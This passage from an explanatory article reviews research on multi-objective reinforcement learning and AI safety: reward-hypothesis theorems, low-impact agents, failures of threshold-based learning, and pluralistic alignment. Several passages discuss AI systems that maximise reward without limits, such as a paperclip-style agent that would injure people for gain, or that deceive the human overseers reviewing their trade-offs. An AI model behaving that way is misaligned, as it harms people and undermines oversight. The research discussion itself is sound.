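Two groups of researchers have since worked out mathematically when Sutton's hypothesis holds. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories (everything that happens in a run) and of gambles between histories. They prove that a scalar reward can express the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The ranking must:

- compare every pair of options (completeness);
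- contain no cycles (transitivity);
- stay the same when someone mixes both options, in the same proportion, with a third (independence);
- have a break-even point, so that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is as good as the middle one (continuity);
- treat time consistently, so that adding the same experience to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between them but never reverses it.

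The last axiom is their own, and the other four are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

Rules with a threshold can violate independence. If the care robot applies its rule to average results, it prefers a3 to a1, because a1 fails on autonomy. If each is mixed half and half with a2, the mixture with a3 averages (0.6, 0.75) and the mixture with a1 averages (0.75, 0.5). Both meet the threshold, so the robot now prefers the mixture with a1. Its preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with a2 in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in a small abstract problem, where the agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another at or above zero.

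If the rule applies to each patient instead, independence holds, because each patient's outcome has a fixed score. Preferences may still be inconsistent over time, since what the robot should do next can depend on what it has already done, but augmenting the state with that history solves this problem.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022), Skalse and Abate reach a blunter conclusion by a similar argument, which they give in full. They show that if some scalar reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule, then so does some linear weighting of the original rewards. The care robot's rule is one of their cases, and no scalar reward reproduces its ranking except in trivial situations, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

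A critic could question two conditions of Skalse and Abate's theorem. The first is that it concerns rules about average results and gives the scalar agent no extra memory of what it has collected. The second is that the reward must rank *all* policies correctly. If the reward only has to make the right policy come out best, the problem nearly disappears, because for any policy that involves no chance and depends only on the current state, some scalar reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that agents rarely find the best policy in a complex task, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. That seems right, since a designer who could reward exactly the right behaviour would already have to know what it was.

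The mathematics in the two papers is compatible, and the papers differ mainly over what counts as a goal. Someone who regards independence as part of rationality can say that a threshold on averages is not a proper goal. But governments cap average pollution and hospitals set targets for average waiting times, and it would be odd to call these institutions irrational. Sutton's hypothesis is therefore too strong as he stated it. This supports Vamplew's case less than one might expect, because where safety means protecting each person in each run, a scalar reward with enough memory can usually express the goal.

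### Evidence from animals

The reply to Silver and colleagues also appeals to biology. Evolution selects for one thing, reproductive fitness, but it has produced animals with many separate drives, including those for food, water, sex and social contact. Responses to salt alone involve taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. Dopamine, the obvious candidate for a single reward signal in the brain, seems to indicate how far a reward differed from what the animal expected, for many kinds of reward. One region of the brain may value different rewards on a common scale, but their relative values vary, with food worth more to a hungry animal.

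This is decent evidence that animals track several objectives, but weak evidence against scalar reward, because a scalar reward for food can also be higher when the agent is hungry, provided that hunger is part of the state. And if selection for a single objective produced creatures with many drives, that is an example of what Silver and colleagues predicted. Vamplew and his colleagues partly concede this in their reply. They accept that a scalar agent might develop its own internal rewards, but argue that building them in deliberately would be more practical. In the journal version, they add that such practical considerations are not an argument against the hypothesis itself.

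### The safety argument

Silver and colleagues had approvingly described a pebble collector that would do almost anything for pebbles. It alarmed Vamplew and his co-authors because it closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known AI safety thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. On his profile page at the Future of Life Institute, a philanthropic organisation concerned with threats to humanity's future, Vamplew gives his main focus as the risks of "unconstrained maximisation of a reward or utility measure". He and Dazeley were the first Australians to join the institute's community of AI safety researchers. Vamplew does not want AI research to halt, and told his university, "We're not saying 'stop, don't make it'."

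Some of the benefit of using several objectives comes from listing more of what matters. Vamplew's line-following robot stopped wriggling backwards once he added a term for forward movement to its scalar reward. Keeping the objectives separate also lets a designer rule out some trade-offs between them. If an agent earns 1 point for a pebble and loses a million for injuring someone, a sufficiently capable agent will injure someone to gain two million pebbles. A rule that first excludes policies likely to injure people rules out that trade for any number of pebbles. A designer could get a similar effect with a scalar reward by capping the points for pebbles, but the separate rule is easier to write and check. Neither design protects against a harm that nobody listed.

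This claim changed between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint's abstract calls using scalar reward to develop AGI "still undesirable", while the journal's calls scalar reward "insufficient for the development of human-aligned artificial general intelligence". Both give the same reason, "unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour". The journal's claim is narrower, because it concerns only aligned AGI, but it is also stronger. The reason does not fully support it, because a high risk of failure makes a method undesirable but does not show that it cannot succeed. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, the conference summary by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), includes a claim that is easier to defend, that scalar rewards will "most likely" not be enough for AGI with guaranteed behaviour because human designers are limited. By 2024 the wording had softened further. *Multi-objective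 Reinforcement Learning*, by Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, says only that scalar rewards "may be problematic" when values or stakeholders conflict.

They propose a review-and-adjust cycle. The AI works out a set of policies that would be best under different utility functions. Someone selects one, perhaps with help from users, and the AI carries it out. An overseer then reviews the outcome and the AI's explanation of the trade-off it made, and can change the utility function, pick another policy or add an overlooked objective. In their example, a parrot is loose in an automated factory. The AI recognises an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against production, so it asks a responsible person or shuts down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the AI has to act at once, and people review the decision afterwards.

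The cycle depends on overseers who can understand and trust the AI's explanations. The authors acknowledge that a superintelligent AI might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for people to follow, and that their approach might not keep such a system manageable. They still think oversight is worth attempting, and that a multi-objective AI would be more transparent. Having several objectives may make the trade-offs it reports clearer, but it does not make the reports honest. They also allow the overseer to be another AGI, or even the AI itself, which would give little protection against the kind of superintelligent AI they worry about.

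On the forum, a sceptical reader agreed that an AI needs a lot of information about human values, but asked what multi-objective RL could do beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels. Vamplew replied that reinforcement learning might not be the best way to build AGI, but that people as influential as Silver and colleagues would probably try it. If they did, he considered a multi-objective approach essential for there to be "any chance" of alignment. With a scalar reward, he argued, designers would struggle to capture every relevant factor, and the agent would struggle to learn the best trade-off and could not adapt when people's values changed. He added that designers could include several ethical theories as separate objectives and have the agent look for the best compromise when the theories conflicted.

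This list of advantages is reasonable, but it doesn't quite answer the question. Most of the items follow fairly directly from splitting the reward, and a compromise between ethical theories still requires somebody to decide how much each one counts. Adaptability is the best candidate for an advantage that goes beyond splitting the reward, since an agent needs special algorithms, as well as extra reward channels, to learn policies for trade-offs that nobody has asked for yet. But adaptability supports a weaker conclusion than "any chance", namely that a multi-objective agent would be easier to correct, provided the people correcting it noticed what was wrong.

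## Tests, limits and new uses, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and Bignold tested the safety argument in practice. Their paper, *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, is about side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its reward does not account for that damage. They gave the agent one reward for doing its task and a separate one for leaving its surroundings as it found them.

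"Potential" is their score for disturbance. A state has a potential of 0 if everything is in its place and −1 if something is not, and at each step the agent receives the change in potential. It loses 1 when it opens a door and regains it when it closes the door. Over a whole run the changes add up to the potential at the end, so the agent is penalised only for what it leaves disturbed.

The four tasks take place on small grids. In Doors, the agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by walking round. In Sokoban, a box is in the way, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner where it can't be retrieved. In the other two tasks, the agent delivers two bottles. Carrying both at once is faster, but the agent may drop one, and in one version a dropped bottle breaks. A performance score, hidden from the agents, represents what the designer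 really wanted. It deducts points for lasting damage, such as 50 for each bottle left on the ground.

The multi-objective agent used thresholded lexicographic ordering, the method from the Deep Sea Treasure tests. It first kept disturbance within a limit and then did its job as well as it could. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) report in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that this was effective in the 2021 experiments, but that the agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning when it risked crossing the limit.

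Smith and his co-authors repeated the four tasks, with 100 repetitions of 5,000 runs each. They compared the thresholded agent with linear weighting and with SFELLA, their own curved utility function, which weights losses much more heavily than gains. The table gives the average hidden score during learning.

| Task | Thresholded agent | Linear, equal weights | Linear, disturbance × 100 | SFELLA |
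|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.05 | 6.54 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.99 |
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.95 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −14.97 | 10.86 | −10.29 |

Linear weighting does badly on Sokoban and Doors when the weights are equal, but when disturbance counts a hundred times as much, it scores at least as well as the thresholded agent on all four tasks. The poor results therefore came from the choice of weights, and they are weaker evidence for Vamplew's view than they first appear. A designer who found good weights could have used a scalar reward here.

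An advantage of the thresholded agent is that nobody needs to find those weights. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the reward for the job by anything from 0.01 to 100, its Sokoban score stayed between 10.77 and 10.88, because no reward for the job could justify more disturbance than the limit allowed. But when they made the disturbance penalty ten times smaller, its score fell to −14.95, so the designer still has to set one number, the limit, correctly in relation to the penalty.

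The thresholded agent reached the best possible performance on all four tasks once it had finished learning, so the scores in the table mostly reflect mistakes it made while learning. Those mistakes matter if a robot has to learn in somebody's home, but much less if it learns in a simulator.

### Missing the best policy when outcomes are random

Vamplew and his colleagues also found problems in their own methods. Most of these problems affect value-based algorithms, which estimate the return from each action and pick the action with the best estimate. Sarsa and the closely related Q-learning are both value-based, and Q-learning is the one they usually adapt to several objectives.

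In a 2022 paper on random environments, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley introduced a problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It can make each leg in three ways:

| Method | Chance of success | Average time, A to B | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

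The trader wants the shortest average time that still lets at least 88% of missions succeed. The best policy is to go out directly and come back indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and has an average time of 14.5.

Q-learning usually fails to find it. From B, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% target, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always returns directly. If it also went out directly, only 81% of missions would succeed, so it has to take the slow, safe route out. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9. The agent goes wrong at B because its choice there doesn't account for the missions that never reached B. The 88% target is an SER criterion, which applies to the average over many runs, but the agent at B has information only about the current run.

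Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, tried three remedies, with 20 trials of each. They also tested whether gradually reducing the learning rate, α, to zero helped, since lucky results late in training would then barely change the estimates.

| Method | Found the best policy, constant α | Found the best policy, falling α |
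|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for losing the ship | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MOSS, which keeps statistics on all runs | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing a complete policy before departure | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Each remedy in the right-hand column has a flaw. The penalty works because an agent that has taken the risky route out arrives at B with a slightly negative total, which steers it towards the safe route home. But when Ding and colleagues added one more stop on the way, that information no longer reached B in time, and the agent found the best policy in none of 20 trials.

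MOSS estimates what happens in the runs that never reach B. It failed every time on a version of the problem with different travel times, where the best policy was to take the indirect route out and the direct route back. Its statistics included runs in which the agent was only experimenting, so its estimate of the odds of reaching B was wrong.

Choosing a complete policy in advance avoids the problem at B, but the number of policies grows too quickly. Space Traders has 9 policies, while a problem with three actions and ten states has 59,049.

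With a constant learning rate, even the agent that chose complete policies failed in 6 of 20 trials because its estimates were noisy. A lucky streak can lift the estimate for a policy that succeeds 81% of the time above 88%, and the agent then switches to that policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a small error in an estimate usually leads to an action that is nearly as good, but near a threshold it can lead to a much worse one.

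These failures belong to a family of algorithms and do not show that vector rewards are a mistake. The study suggests trying policy-gradient methods, which adjust the whole policy at once. But many of these methods produce policies that involve chance, so the drug-treatment objection to mixture policies applies to them too.

### Value function interference

Space Traders is hard for an agent meant to do well on average across runs. An agent meant to do well in each individual run (the ESR criterion) has a different problem. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call it value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

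Their example has three objectives, and the utility is twice the result on the first minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Either way the utility is 14 − 5 = 9. Another action always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 16 − 9 = 7. The random action is therefore better in every run.

A value-based agent stores the average result for each action. For the random action, this average is (7, −3, −3), a result that never happens, and its utility is only 5. The agent compares 5 with 7 and picks the wrong action. In experiments with 100 trials at each setting, all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or lower ended with the wrong choice.

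Interference can also occur in an environment with no randomness. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. One room offers both of the results worth 9, and the best result in the other is worth 7. Because the two options in the better room are tied, the agent picks between them at random, so its estimate for the room drifts towards (7, −3, −3) and it learns to avoid the room. Breaking ties by a fixed rule reduced the share of trials that ended with the wrong room by almost 30 percentage points. At some settings the agent still ended with the wrong room in every trial, apparently because its estimate of which option was better kept changing while it learned.

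The same paper looks at overestimation, a common fault of Q-learning. If an agent overestimates every action by the same amount, the ranking stays the same under linear weighting but can change completely under a threshold. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a limit of 13 steps, a policy that takes 14 steps exceeds the limit and ranks eighth. Adding 2.5 to every estimate makes the policy appear to take 11.5 steps and moves it to first place.

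All these problems are tiny, and several were designed to make the fault appear, so the results cannot show how often it matters in practice. They still pose a difficulty for Vamplew's wider case, because his 2018 argument relied on nonlinear utility functions, the kind that make these algorithms unreliable.

### An agent that needs rewards after training

In April 2026, Vamplew and Foale published a short note, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, about another drawback of nonlinear utility, which they say researchers had overlooked.

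Suppose an agent divides rewards between two people, and the utility of a run is the smaller of their two totals. In the first step, chance gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In the second step, the agent chooses who gets another 4. If it remembers who got the first 4, it gives the next 4 to the other person, so the totals are always (4, 4) and the utility is always 4. If it doesn't remember, it picks the right person only half the time, and otherwise the totals are (8, 0) or (0, 8) and the utility is 0. Its average utility is then 2, whether it always picks the same person or picks at random.

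The agent therefore needs an augmented state, as MORL researchers already knew. The new point is that the agent must keep receiving rewards after training to maintain that state, whereas an ordinary agent in a stable environment no longer needs them. Engineers sometimes train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids using thermal cameras, motion capture and other instruments that measure success, then deploy the robots without them. A robot with an augmented state would still need those instruments. Video games and online trading don't have this difficulty, because the rewards remain available.

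The note presents this as a difference between MORL and scalar reinforcement learning, but a scalar agent with the same goal would also have to know who had received the first 4.

Vamplew and Foale propose training a reward model, a program that predicts the reward for each step from the action and the situations before and after it. This is much easier than inferring a reward from people's preferences, as developers often do for language models, because the true rewards are available during training. After deployment, the model's predictions replace the missing rewards.

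But the model predicts averages. In the example it predicts (2, 2) for the first step, a reward that never occurs, so an agent that relies on it has to guess again. Suppose there is also a safe path that always ends with (3, 3), worth 3. An agent that can see its real rewards should take the risky path, which is worth 4 to it. If it can't see them, the risky path is worth only 2, and it should take the safe one. Vamplew and Foale therefore conclude that if rewards will be missing after deployment, the agent should learn from the model's predictions from the start.

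That works in their example but not in general. Suppose the second step of the risky path also offered 2 to each person. The model would predict totals of (4, 4), worth 4, so the agent would learn to take the risky path. The actual totals would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), worth only 2, and the safe path would have been better. A sounder method would probably show the agent in training only what it will see after deployment, but score it on the true rewards. The note comes close to this when it suggests techniques from research on agents that have extra information only while they learn.

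### People who disagree

The two people in that example want the same thing, a bigger share, but people may also disagree about what an AI should try to do. Making AI work for people with different values is called pluralistic alignment. Vamplew and colleagues gave an overview of what MORL could contribute in a 2024 paper for a workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. If each value has its own reward, people can agree on what the rewards measure and still disagree about how much each one matters.

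*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this idea into an algorithm. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez of Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid led the work, with Vamplew as second author and Dazeley as third. The team assumes that the members of a society more or less agree on what a value such as safety means, but differ in how much weight they give it.

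The algorithm shows each person pairs of behaviours, and the person says which is better for each value and which they prefer overall. It learns a vector reward from the answers about single values and several sets of weights from the overall preferences. It assigns each person to the set that best predicts their choices and learns a policy for each group. During learning, it keeps collecting comparisons of behaviours that its current policies produce, because a reward that fits old examples may fail on new ones.

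They tested it on two simulated societies. In one, 15 artificial firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 artificial car users weighed reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The table compares the new algorithm with PbMORL, an existing method that does not look for groups.

| | New algorithm | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preferences predicted correctly | 96.8% | 92.2% |
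| Car users: overall preferences predicted correctly | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Car users: judgements about safety predicted correctly | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car users: judgements about comfort predicted correctly | 74.8% | 64.9% |

Overall predictions for the car users improve only slightly. The larger gains are in learning what each value means, which matters if people are going to inspect the result. The new algorithm's questions are also easier to answer because they cover only people's own views, while PbMORL may require a preference under any set of weights.

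The algorithm found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the five that the researchers had built in. It found only four to six groups of car users, who had 14 different sets of weights. A short summary has to leave out some detail. The policies were usually near the Pareto front but not on it. For the firefighters, fewer than half of the groups' weights led to a policy exactly on the front.

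The simulated people also chose by linear weighting, so the tests excluded the preferences that Vamplew has long argued linear weighting cannot represent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list nonlinear value systems as future work. Because each group gets its own policy, the algorithm never has to settle a disagreement. This is fine for a car with one passenger, but not for a city's traffic lights, which can follow only one policy at a time.

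### Use by other researchers, and funding

Other researchers have built most directly on the side-effects work. Smith and his co-authors tested their own functions on its four tasks, and one co-author, Robert Klassert, turned the bottle tasks into public software. The Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles* documents these tasks as part of MO-Gymnasium, a collection of multi-objective test problems, and credits the 2021 paper.

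The link to language models is weaker. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by a different group, cites the 2021 practical guide to MORL that Vamplew co-wrote, but a citation is little evidence of influence. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, researchers in generative AI have mostly handled differing preferences by personalising models or grouping users. Neither approach requires a separate reward for each value.

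Founders Pledge, a charitable initiative based in the UK, funds part of Vamplew's safety research. Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024) announced that he and Foale had won a grant from it to study how MORL could make advanced AI safer. The $126,500 grant covers 2023 to 2026, and his defence-funded projects have been larger.

With Dazeley, they have also sought money to study rewards that fail to capture what their designers want, a problem that goes back to the Lego robot. In *Mitigating reward misspecification in reinforcement learning*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, the three asked for enough to run a six-month pilot study using an existing collection of reward specifications. With full funding, they would spend another six months gathering specifications for a more complex task and trying the most promising methods on them.
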